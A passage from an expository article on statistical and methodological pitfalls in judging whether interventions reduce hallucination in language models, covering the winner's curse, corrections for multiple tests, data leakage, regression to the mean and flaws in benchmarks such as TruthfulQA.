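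If 100 interventions have no effect on hallucination, each still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. The chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Some significant results may be increases in hallucination, but the chance of at least one significant reduction is still 92%.

| Useless interventions tried | Expected reduction from the best one | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 |
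|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 40% |
| 100 | 3.5 points | 99% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 points | Almost 100% |

The bias, often called the winner's curse, grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. With 2,000 questions, the best of 100 useless interventions would appear to reduce hallucination by about 1.8 points.

The winner's measured effect is also too large, on average, when some interventions do work. Suppose the true effects of the 100 interventions average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 points, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.41²), or 1.7 points, and the best one should show a reduction of about 4.3 points. On average, only a third of that reduction is real, because the true effects account for a third of the variance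 in the measured effects (1 / (1 + 2)).

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures this bias. In these loops, a language model repeatedly proposes changes, and the system chooses which to keep by their scores on a selection set. After 19 rounds, the gain on a 16-item selection set exceeded the gain on 300 new items by an average of 10.8 points. The gap was 6.1 points with 64 selection items and 1.8 points with 256.

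The bias can be much smaller when the candidates differ clearly in quality. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, is too high by 0.9 points. The leaderboard ranks 173 models on 500 programming tasks, but only the few near the top have a real chance of coming first. Good models also tend to solve the same tasks, so chance creates smaller differences between their scores.

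Xu and colleagues' method would also work for feature interventions if the researcher has kept every candidate's result on every question. It draws many random samples of about 270 of the 500 tasks, finds the winner in each, and measures how far that winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. The average excess, scaled down because the samples are smaller, estimates the bias in the winner's score. They use smaller samples because the usual bootstrap is unreliable when several candidates are nearly tied. They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

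### Correcting for many tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The simplest way to keep it below 5% across m tests is the Bonferroni correction, which compares each p-value with 0.05 / m. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / m, the next smallest with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Vankadaru and colleagues used Holm's method for their 16 tests on medical models.

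The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results the researcher accepts. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level, such as 5%. If all m interventions were useless, about m × t of them would have a p-value below t. So if k results fall below t, the false share is at most about m × t / k. Setting this bound to 0.05 and solving for t gives a threshold of 0.05 × k / m for the k-th smallest p-value. The researcher finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value meets its threshold, then accepts the results with the k smallest p-values.

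Here are both methods applied to eight interventions:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Accepted by Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Accepted by Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | Yes | 0.0063 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0071 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | No | 0.0188 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.0100 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0313 | Yes |
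| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0375 | No |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0438 | No |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Six results would count as significant without a correction, compared with one under Bonferroni, two under Holm and five under Benjamini-Hochberg. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, but it still counts as significant because the fifth-smallest meets its threshold. Holm's error-rate guarantee holds however the tests are correlated, while Benjamini-Hochberg's requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation.

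Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate when selecting from an SAE's 32,768 units. Even if no unit were related to the sentiment of a film review, about 1,600 would correlate with it at p < 0.05. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active units and created a "knockoff" of each, an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other units but no additional information about the sentiment. Enkhbayar then gave a classifier both the units and their knockoffs. A knockoff can get more weight than its original only by chance, so the number that do indicates how many real units also got their weight by chance. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of the 512 units passed.

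The false discovery rate is an average over repeated analyses, so more than 10% of the 129 selected units could be false positives in a single analysis. Enkhbayar therefore goes too far in writing that researchers can report that at most 10% are. The test can also miss real associations, so the other 383 units aren't necessarily noise. The 10% limit on the average is guaranteed only if the knockoffs have the same distribution as the units. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but an SAE unit is exactly zero whenever it is inactive.

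### The permutation test on the maximum

Corrections based on the number of tests can be too strict when many features are near-copies. If 100 features form ten groups of near-copies, the best one is about as likely to look good by chance as the best of ten distinct features. A permutation test on the maximum accounts for this even if the researcher doesn't know the groups.

To run the permutation test, the researcher shuffles the true and false labels among the outputs, recalculates every feature's separation score and records the highest. After 1,000 shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maximum scores is the threshold. If no feature is related to hallucination, the chance that any real score exceeds the threshold is 5%. Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between features, so the scores of near-identical features rise and fall together in every shuffle. If several outputs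 concern the same person or document, the shuffle has to move their labels as a block.

The same idea works for comparing the interventions themselves. The researcher picks questions at random, reverses the sign of every intervention's paired difference on those questions, and records the largest average reduction. This approximation is good when there are many questions.

### Exploration and confirmation

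These corrections can be too strict for exploration, as researchers often object. With 10,000 SAE units, the first Holm threshold is 0.000005. On 500 questions with 10% discordant pairs, a unit would pass only if the measured reduction in hallucination were at least about 6.5 points. A unit that truly reduces hallucination by 4 points would pass only about 4% of the time.

Researchers should explore and confirm on separate data. During exploration, they can rank all 10,000 units by any criterion, read examples, follow hunches and ignore p-values. They then test the most promising unit on 500 new questions. Because this is a single test, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and a true reduction of 4 points has about an 81% chance of being significant. The shortlist should stay short because testing 20 units requires a stricter threshold for each, which lowers that chance to about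 42%.

The test on new data has to include the intervention itself, because discovery shows only that a feature is associated with the behaviour, even after correcting for the number of features tested. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select units on 7,063 prompts, then tested interventions on those units with 1,755 other prompts. In one example, which they chose after the main analysis, Gemma 2 completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked of 39 selected units barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40.

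Across the four models in that study, predictions based on association got the direction of the change right for only 17% to 35% of the units that had an effect when switched off. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, were right 91% to 97% of the time. Gradients are therefore better for choosing a shortlist, but the shortlisted units still need to be tested on new questions.

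### Discovery, tuning and test data

In most feature studies, the researcher selects a feature and sets the layer, strength and prompt. The researcher should ideally use three sets of data: a discovery set for finding the feature, a tuning set for choosing the settings, and a test set used only once, after everything else is fixed. A strength chosen on the discovery set may suit only those examples, and choosing it on the test set brings back the winner's curse.

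*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a similar split in a study of what SAE units mean. The study used 60% of the data to train the SAEs, 20% to match each unit with the word it responded to most, and 20% to test whether removing the unit made the model worse at predicting that word specifically. Of 405 units, 45% passed the last test, compared with 0.5% of control units with similar activity. The test did not correct for the number of units, but only about 2.5% of units with no such effect, or about ten of the 405, would pass by chance, so chance can't explain why more than 180 passed.

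When there are too few questions for three sets, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. In each round, the researcher runs the entire search on the training folds, with further splits inside them for tuning, and tests only the winner on the remaining fold. Each round may select a different feature, so the average result measures how well the search procedure works rather than how well one intervention works.

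*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for automatic prompt search, separating the question of which candidate did best on the data at hand from the question of how well the winner of a new search would do on new data. A claim that a method reduces hallucination concerns the second question. The paper's remedy is to fix a shortlist of candidates and then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them.

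However, in their main experiments the weighting hardly favours the best candidate. With their formula and setting, a candidate with 65% accuracy gets a weight of 51% and one with 60% gets 49%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average score. Someone who intends to use only the winner would need a weighting that favours the best candidate more strongly.

### Leakage between the sets

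Separate sets don't help if they contain nearly the same questions. Suppose "Where was LeBron James born?" is in the discovery set and "What is LeBron James's birthplace?" is in the test set. A probe could do well on the second question by learning that the model is right about LeBron James, without learning anything general about hallucination. Different questions can cause the same problem if they share a person, a source document, or an unusual topic.

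*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, reports that results in its own earlier versions and in a previous paper on the same model were inflated by a faulty data split. Each source item had produced several rows of data, and a random split put rows from the same item in both the training and test sets. The new version keeps all the answers to a question on the same side of the split and checks this in code.

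How strict the split should be depends on the claim. If the claim is that a feature detects unknown people in general, no person should appear in more than one set. If the claim covers topics the researcher never examined, whole topics have to stay out of the discovery and tuning sets. Public datasets often contain paraphrases, so it is also sensible to compare the wording of questions across the sets to find near-duplicates.

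### Worn-out test sets and preregistration

A test set becomes less reliable each time its results guide a revision. A researcher who looks at the test result, changes the intervention strength and tests again is using the test set for tuning. After 20 revisions that have no real effect, the best version should still show a reduction of about 2.6 percentage points on 500 questions, provided each revision changes an independently drawn 10% of the labels. The same thing happens more slowly when many research groups use one public benchmark and only the successful methods get published.

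Small improvements on a popular benchmark are therefore weak evidence. In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point bias that Xu and colleagues estimated. They point out that this bias comes from sampling noise, not from developers tuning their models to known questions, so keeping the questions secret doesn't remove it. Testing the winner on new questions does, provided the researcher chooses the winner before seeing those results.

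Preregistration lets readers check that the researcher fixed the feature and settings before the final test. Before running that test, the researcher publishes a dated plan that names the feature, layer, strength, prompt, judge, main measure and number of questions, and any rule for excluding questions or stopping early. The researcher can still run other analyses, but readers can see that they came later. For a feature intervention, the plan can be the code with every setting fixed.

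### Testing only the questions that failed before

Some researchers test an intervention only on questions that the model got wrong earlier. This makes almost any intervention look effective because of regression to the mean. When researchers select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, their next result tends to be less extreme.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them easy ones that it gets wrong 20% of the time and half hard ones that it gets wrong 80% of the time. On average, it gets 100 easy questions and 400 hard ones wrong on the first attempt. If it tries those 500 questions again with no intervention, it gets 20 of the easy ones and 320 of the hard ones wrong. Its error rate on the 500 questions it first got wrong has fallen from 100% to 68%. On the other 500, the error rate has risen from 0% to 32%, so the overall rate is still 50%.

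Requiring more failures doesn't remove the effect. Almost all the questions that the model fails six times in a row are hard, but it will still get 20% of them right on the seventh attempt. The remedy is to rerun both the modified and unmodified models on the selected questions and count only the difference between their scores. Testing on all the questions is better still, because it also shows how many correct answers the intervention makes wrong.

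Selecting questions that the model got right causes the opposite error. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Claude Haiku received guidance from the larger Claude Opus on problems that both had already solved. On two very difficult benchmarks, Haiku then got 69% to 83% of these problems wrong, which made the guidance look harmful. But Haiku failed about as often when it retried the problems without guidance.

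*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found the same pattern in pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families. Questions with low initial accuracy mostly improved, and those with high initial accuracy mostly got worse. Regression to the mean did not explain all of the changes, since different subjects got worse in the two families.

### What Inference-Time Intervention tuned on what

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later steering studies built on. The researchers used LLaMA-7B, an early open model with 1,024 attention heads, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a flawed benchmark. They fitted a probe to each head to separate true answers from false ones and kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model generated text, they shifted each selected head's activations towards their average for true answers, by 15 times the standard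 deviation along that direction.

Li and colleagues chose the number of attention heads and the intervention strength by trying a range of values on 81 of the questions. For most of the final results, they used two-fold cross-validation, selecting the heads and directions on one half of the questions and testing on the other. This keeps the test questions out of that selection. But they don't say that they removed the 81 tuning questions from the test halves, so the final score may include questions that helped set the number of heads and the strength.

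If Li and colleagues tried 30 settings and the scores were independent, choosing the best one would inflate its score on the 81 questions by about 11 points. Those questions are a tenth of the total, so the overall score would rise by only about 1 point. They also chose the type of direction by comparing three types on the cross-validated results. The best type scored 42.3% and the runner-up 34.8%. Choosing among three types could not have created a gap that wide.

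The score in the table is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model that always replies "I have no comment" would score zero.

| | Before | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, directions from 5% of the questions | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| The same, with example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 51.4% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA trained to follow instructions) | 32.5% | 65.1% |
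| Vicuna (another such model) | 51.5% | 74.0% |

A random direction raised LLaMA's score by only 0.7 points, so the choice of direction matters. But putting example answers in the prompt worked better than the intervention alone, and adding the intervention to that prompt raised the score by only 1.9 points. That gain could easily be noise, because the cross-validated score had a standard deviation of 5 points over five runs, although Li and colleagues call their results stable across seeds. In Vicuna, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6% but lowered the share of informative answers from about 93% to 84%.

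The strongest evidence that the result isn't a product of tuning comes from three other benchmarks, tested with the same directions and settings. The model's accuracy rose on all three, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These tests compared the probabilities of given answers, so they don't show that the model wrote fewer false statements.

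### HACK: errors despite knowledge and errors of ignorance

Steering adds no facts to a model, so it should correct only errors where the model already stores the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They sampled six answers to each question from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If all six were wrong, they classed the question as unknown to the model. If all six were right, they classed it as known and asked it again with a different prompt, such as a chatty request for help or an instruction to be accurate. The models then got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

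For each type of error, the researchers calculated a steering direction from the difference between correct and wrong answers. They used 70% of the examples for this, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random splits. They tuned on only one of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt type, comparing eight settings there. They chose the setting that did the least damage to correct answers, although others fixed twice as many errors. The winner's curse should therefore hardly affect the share of errors fixed.

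On TriviaQA, steering fixed 13% to 21% of the errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the errors of ignorance. The rate was higher for errors despite knowledge in all 24 combinations, which supports the distinction between the two types. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the higher rate, because the models always picked the most probable token and would have repeated nearly all of those errors without steering. The rate for errors of ignorance is less certain, because Simhi and colleagues identified the unknown questions with one prompt and apparently tested them with another. The new wording alone may have fixed some errors.

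These percentages don't show whether steering makes a model more accurate overall, because the test sets contain far more errors than normal use would. We can calculate the net effect from the study's other results. With the accuracy prompts on TriviaQA, Llama gets about 53 of every 1,000 known questions wrong. Steering corrects 16.8% of those errors, or about 9, but it also makes 4.5% of the 947 correct answers wrong, or about 43. The number of wrong answers therefore rises from about 53 to 87.

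The same calculation gives a net increase in errors for 23 of the 24 combinations, though only a slight one in two of them. The exception is Mistral on Natural Questions with the accuracy prompts, where steering fixes about 22 answers per 1,000 and breaks 13. This doesn't undermine Simhi and colleagues' argument, because they used steering to check their classification. But using such a direction to reduce hallucination would require a detector that picks out likely errors, so that only those answers are steered.

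### What the Whisper study tuned on what

The study of Whisper by Aparin and colleagues had much more data, with 61,896 training clips and 26,963 test clips without speech. They fitted the classifier and tuned the steering strength and the number of SAE units on the training clips, and kept the test clips for the final evaluation. The small model's hallucination rate fell by 58 percentage points. The standard error on that many clips is well under 1 point, so a search over a few dozen settings could not produce a fall that large by luck.

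They did use the test clips for one choice, which of four sound collections to train the classifier on. They selected the largest because its classifier did best, or nearly so, on those clips. This leak is minor, since the largest and most varied collection would have been the natural choice anyway.

How Aparin and colleagues measured the harm to real transcription is a greater concern. While tuning, they monitored transcription errors on recordings of speech, but they list no separate speech data for tuning. They therefore seem to have reported the harm on the same recordings they monitored. One of the datasets, LibriSpeech, comes with development sets that they could have used instead.

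The table shows the settings with the lowest hallucination rate on the full test set, excluding one that made the transcriptions unusable. All figures are percentages. Word errors come from the easier of the two LibriSpeech test sets, and character errors come from AISHELL-1, a Chinese dataset.

| | Small model | Small, steered | Large model | Large, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate without speech | 72.6 | 14.1 | 86.9 | 27.3 |
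| English word errors | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Chinese character errors | 27.0 | 93.0 | 10.5 | 66.2 |

English transcription gets somewhat worse, but Chinese transcription becomes almost useless. Aparin and colleagues suggest this is partly because the SAE had no Chinese speech in its training data. Their summary mentions only a small increase in word errors, which they measured for English.

The tuning criterion matters because a search based only on the hallucination rate would have selected the small model's first layer. Steering there lowered the rate to 0.9%, the best figure in the study, but raised English word errors above 100%, meaning more errors than words to transcribe. This result was left out of the paper's headline. The hallucination rate is the share of clips that pass Whisper's own speech-detection filter, so an intervention that wrecks the model can bring it close to zero.

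For the large model, the lowest rate came from steering two layers at a strength of 3.5, although tuning had selected a strength of 5. Aparin and colleagues don't explain how they chose this combination. Steering only the last layer at the tuned strength gave a rate almost as low, 29.0%, with an English word error rate of 2.4% instead of 3.7%.

Aparin and colleagues also compare SAE steering with Calm-Whisper, which modifies a few attention heads in the large model. On UrbanSound8K, a set of city noises, the fine-tuned version of Calm-Whisper had a hallucination rate of 15.5%, against 19.9% for SAE steering. But Calm-Whisper's developers used UrbanSound8K to choose which heads to modify, whereas Aparin and colleagues kept it out of their tuning. Calm-Whisper's lead might therefore shrink on new recordings. However, Calm-Whisper also did much less damage to English transcription than SAE steering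 did, with a word error rate of 2.2%.

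## Other datasets, other models and adversarial questions

A held-out set usually comes from the same dataset as the questions used to find the feature. The two sets then share question writers, topics, wording and scoring, so an intervention can pass the test even if it only works because of a quirk of that dataset. Stronger tests use other datasets, other models or adversarial questions.

### What each kind of new data can show

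| Test data | What is new | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out split | The questions | The intervention works on questions written and scored in the same way |
| New dataset | Authors, topics and wording | The effect doesn't depend on one dataset's quirks |
| New task format | How the model answers, such as writing instead of choosing | The effect isn't limited to one way of answering |
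| New model | The network, so the researcher has to find the feature again | The method works more widely, though with a different vector |
| Adversarial set | Items that someone chose or built to cause failures | The effect survives the particular weaknesses those items target |

The feature, layer and strength should stay fixed in every test except the one on a new model. If the strength is retuned on a new dataset, success there shows only that the method can work with retuning.

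*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses the weakest test, splitting 81 TruthfulQA questions into one part for finding the steering vector and another for evaluation. A rate near 50% on so few questions has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way, and a success would be evidence only about TruthfulQA questions.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also tests honesty steering on an outside benchmark, MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Three steering methods raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond the scenarios written for the study, but it isn't evidence that the model makes fewer false statements, because a model that honestly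 states a mistaken belief still hallucinates.

### TruthfulQA and the model it targeted

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is designed to detect "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. For example, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck when asked what happens if you smash a mirror.

They selected questions using that same model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong, sampled several answers to each from GPT-3, and discarded the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on GPT-3. More than half of the 817 questions are in the benchmark partly because one model from 2020 did not consistently answer them correctly. A newer model may get more of them right,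 and it may also have trained on them, since they have been public since 2021.

GPT-3 might have failed some of the questions because of their odd wording rather than a misconception. Lin and colleagues checked this by changing one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. The largest models did well on these matched controls, and paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores, so wording alone doesn't explain most of the failures.

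The best GPT-3 setup gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. But "No comment" counts as truthful, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative.

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA to test models without using any of its questions in the prompt or to tune settings. They suspected that if a model were given examples from the benchmark, its score would overstate its truthfulness elsewhere. Many steering studies don't test models this way. Inference-Time Intervention, for example, finds its directions on some TruthfulQA questions and tests them on others, so the directions can reflect other things the benchmark's true answers have in common besides being true.

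### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

TruthfulQA also has multiple-choice versions, which *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes. In MC1, each question has one true option, and the score is how often the model gives that option the highest probability. The paper still uses MC1 as its main measure. In MC2, several options may be true, and the score is the share of probability the model gives to the true ones.

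*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. TurnTrout is Alex Turner, who did the work at Google DeepMind.

The decision tree combines two test-taking tricks. One eliminates any option that implies another, since only one option can be correct. If one option says a song is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, both must be wrong. The other trick picks the odd one out, such as "nothing happens" in a list of disasters. Turner worked out by hand how often these tricks would succeed on 256 questions, where random guessing gets about 22%. When Gemini applied the tricks without seeing the questions, it got two thirds right.

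The benchmark's creators responded with a binary version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar format and length where possible. They recommended using it from then on, but argued that past results were probably valid because nearly all models did better on the binary version. If the extra options had been helping models identify the true answer, capable models should have done worse without them. This is weak evidence, since removing options also raises the score for guessing to 50%. A better defence of the older results is that the original scoring method calculates the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the other options, so the model can't compare them to find the odd one out.

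The binary version has problems too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time. Flaws in the benchmark don't account for all of this accuracy, because some answers are true whatever the question was. A model can pick out "Coughing cannot stop a heart attack", for example, if it knows that fact.

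Chandak and colleagues recommend having the model write its own answer and having a second model check whether it matches a reference answer. On mathematics problems, the grades from a small matching model with 1.7 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.97 with the true grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice scores on the same problems reached only 0.26. A study that reports fewer hallucinations on a multiple-choice test should therefore also report results when the model writes its own answers.

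### Rewarding negation, hedging and refusal

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether surface features alone could separate true from false answers in the 790 binary pairs. It measured six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether the answer starts with one, the rate of hedging words, length, average word length and variety of vocabulary. A classifier using only these features had an AUC of 0.715, which fell to 0.592 without the negation features.

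To clean the benchmark, they repeatedly removed the pair whose surface features most favoured the right answer and refitted the classifier, until the AUC was no higher than 0.53. They then restored any pairs that didn't raise it above 0.53 again. The remaining 476 pairs have an AUC of 0.528. That figure is partly a product of the search, because they chose the pairs using the same measure. Other features might still reveal the right answers.

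Negation and truth are naturally linked in a test of misconceptions, where the right answer is often "no". Steering could therefore raise the score by making the model favour negative answers, without making it any better at recognising truth. Suppose the true answer is the more negative one in 50 of 100 pairs, the false answer is more negative in 10, and the other 40 show no difference. A model that guesses gets about 50 right. If steering makes it choose the more negative answer 80% of the time whenever there is one, it gets 40 of the 50 right, 2 of the 10 and 20 of the 40, so its score rises from 50% to 62%.

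Namjoo and colleagues found evidence that probes do learn such clues. They trained probes on the internal representations of nine models, using either the full benchmark or the cleaned one. They tested the probes on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was long, hedged and negative and the true answer was a plain positive statement. Five of the nine probes trained on the full benchmark did worse than guessing, and the one for Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer in only 27% of these pairs. Training on the cleaned benchmark raised the Llama probe's score to 45%, still below chance. On 131 pairs with naturally worded answers, the Llama probe scored 63% after training on the full benchmark and 61% after training on the cleaned one.

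A steering direction found from the same answers could easily have the same flaw. Namjoo and colleagues tested probes rather than steering, so it is still unknown how much of any published gain comes from phrasing.

In written answers, the shortcut can be hedging or refusal. Answers such as "some people believe this" and "I have no comment" avoid asserting the misconception. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that Inference-Time Intervention and another common steering method, CAA, tend to make models refuse. One of its own methods, which chooses the steering direction to suit the input, reduced refusals from 31% of answers to 8%.

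Lin and colleagues' matched controls would help to detect whether steering makes a model reject claims in general. If the model rejects ordinary facts as well as misconceptions, its accuracy on the controls should fall.

Testing on another benchmark may not remove this problem. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, and the same six features separate them with an AUC of 0.973. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, so it is hardly a new dataset for a method developed on HaluEval.

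### When the model changes

Turner and Mark Kurzeja also tried steering Google's Gemini 1.5 models to be more truthful. They trained a vector on 256 TruthfulQA questions to make the right option more likely than the wrong one. In the first version of the models, this raised multiple-choice scores by more than 10 points and appeared to help with written answers too.

Google then updated the models. Steering still raised the multiple-choice score from 75% to 92.6%, but putting the 256 questions in the prompt raised it to 95%. Steering made written answers slightly worse. An earlier improvement on HaluEval turned out to come from a labelling error that had reversed every correct answer. The project ended because steering no longer beat simpler methods.

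Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, re-tested a better-known method, DoLa, on ten models. DoLa changes how a model chooses its next token. It reads token probabilities from the final layer and from an earlier one, then scores each plausible token by how much its probability has grown:

score = log(probability at the final layer / probability at the earlier layer)

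The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so the tokens that gain most there should be more factual. The original study tested only first-generation LLaMA models. In the table below, FACTOR is a second benchmark, in which the model must identify the correct continuation of a news text.

| Model | MC1 before and after | MC2 before and after | FACTOR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
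| LLaMA 7B | 0.26→0.32 | 0.41→0.52 | 0.58→0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29→0.29 | 0.43→0.44 | 0.72→0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32→0.32 | 0.49→0.49 | 0.76→0.76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23→0.26 | 0.37→0.52 | 0.51→0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32→0.32 | 0.48→0.48 | 0.76→0.76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25→0.25 | 0.40→0.40 | 0.67→0.67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39→0.37 | 0.58→0.51 | 0.69→0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37→0.34 | 0.54→0.54 | 0.83→0.82 |
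| Llama 3 70B | 0.35→0.35 | 0.56→0.56 | 0.85→0.86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44→0.39 | 0.63→0.46 | 0.82→0.82 |

MC1 rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. If anything, these results are too favourable to DoLa, because Da Silva and colleagues report each model's best settings by MC1 score. Pythia's gains on TruthfulQA came with a loss on FACTOR, so they may not reflect better factual recall.

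Da Silva and colleagues also found a scoring error in the original study. An answer's score should be the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, but DoLa's raw scores can be positive. A token whose probability grows from 0.2 to 0.6 scores about 1.1, so ten such tokens score 11 and five score 5.5, and the longer answer scores higher only because it is longer. Converting the raw scores to log-probabilities before adding them up reduced LLaMA 7B's MC2 with DoLa from 0.64 to 0.52. The baseline was 0.41, so the correction cut the improvement from 23 points to 11.

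They suggest why the method rarely transfers. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low until the same layer, where both rose sharply, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one reveals little about which answer is right.

Results also vary between models for other steering methods. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that two methods improved accuracy on a test of extrinsic hallucination by roughly 50% over the baseline in Llama 3.1 8B, but none of the methods it tested had much effect in Gemma 2 2B or the Qwen models. A reduction in hallucination in one model is therefore only weak evidence that the same method would reduce it in another.

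### Hallucination neurons in other domains

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether H-Neurons found in one domain detect errors in another. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. For each model, they fitted a sparse probe in each domain and tested it in all six. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains.

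They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. However, the domains differ in format as well as subject. The trivia questions require a written answer, the finance task is to classify a sentence's sentiment, and the code task is to say whether a program has a vulnerability. A wrong label in the finance or code task is an error, but it can hardly be called a hallucination.

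Differences in format could also explain the pattern of transfer. The best transfer was between law and science, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning, but both tests are also multiple-choice. Cavus and colleagues' trivia probe also worked well on biomedical questions, which cover a different subject in much the same format.

Format could explain why some probes did worse than guessing. In Nemotron 4B, a probe trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral judgment. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as neurons that signal errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. But suppose the model's errors are mostly "yes" answers on code and mostly "no" answers on moral questions. A probe that only detects "yes" would then score above 0.5 on code and below 0.5 on moral questions. Testing one subject in two formats, and two subjects in one format,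 would distinguish these explanations. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 items.

Vaddi and Vaddi then intervened on the neurons in three of the models, using 200 held-out questions per domain. Switching off a domain's own H-Neurons raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). That p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.6 points, which is precise enough to show that the average effect was close to zero. Tripling the neurons' activity had an equally negligible effect, as did changing random neurons.

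This finding supports the view that H-Neurons can detect errors without controlling them. But since even tripling their activity barely changed the results, the intervention may have been too weak to affect the answers. The finding also doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured over-compliance instead of factual accuracy.

### Questions that are hard for the model

Adversarial evaluation can target the model or the intervention. TruthfulQA targets the model, since its creators selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong. POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in images, also targets the model but doesn't use any particular model to choose its questions.

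Li, Du and colleagues (2023) built POPE, described in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, after finding that models often hallucinate objects that are common in the training images or usually appear with something in the picture. For each of 500 images, the test has questions about three objects that are present and three that are absent. For a photograph of a dinner table, an absent object in the random set might be a zebra. In the popular set it might be a car, because cars are common across the dataset, and in the adversarial set it might be a fork, because forks often appear on dinner tables.

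InstructBLIP, one of the models in the study, was 88.7% accurate on the random set, 81.4% on the popular set and 74.4% on the adversarial set. It recognised about 93% to 94% of the present objects in each set, so nearly all the difference came from the absent ones. It said "yes" to 16% of absent objects in the random set, 31% in the popular set and 45% in the adversarial set, as calculated from the published figures. An intervention that helps only on the random set may leave the model just as likely to report an absent fork because the image shows a dinner table.

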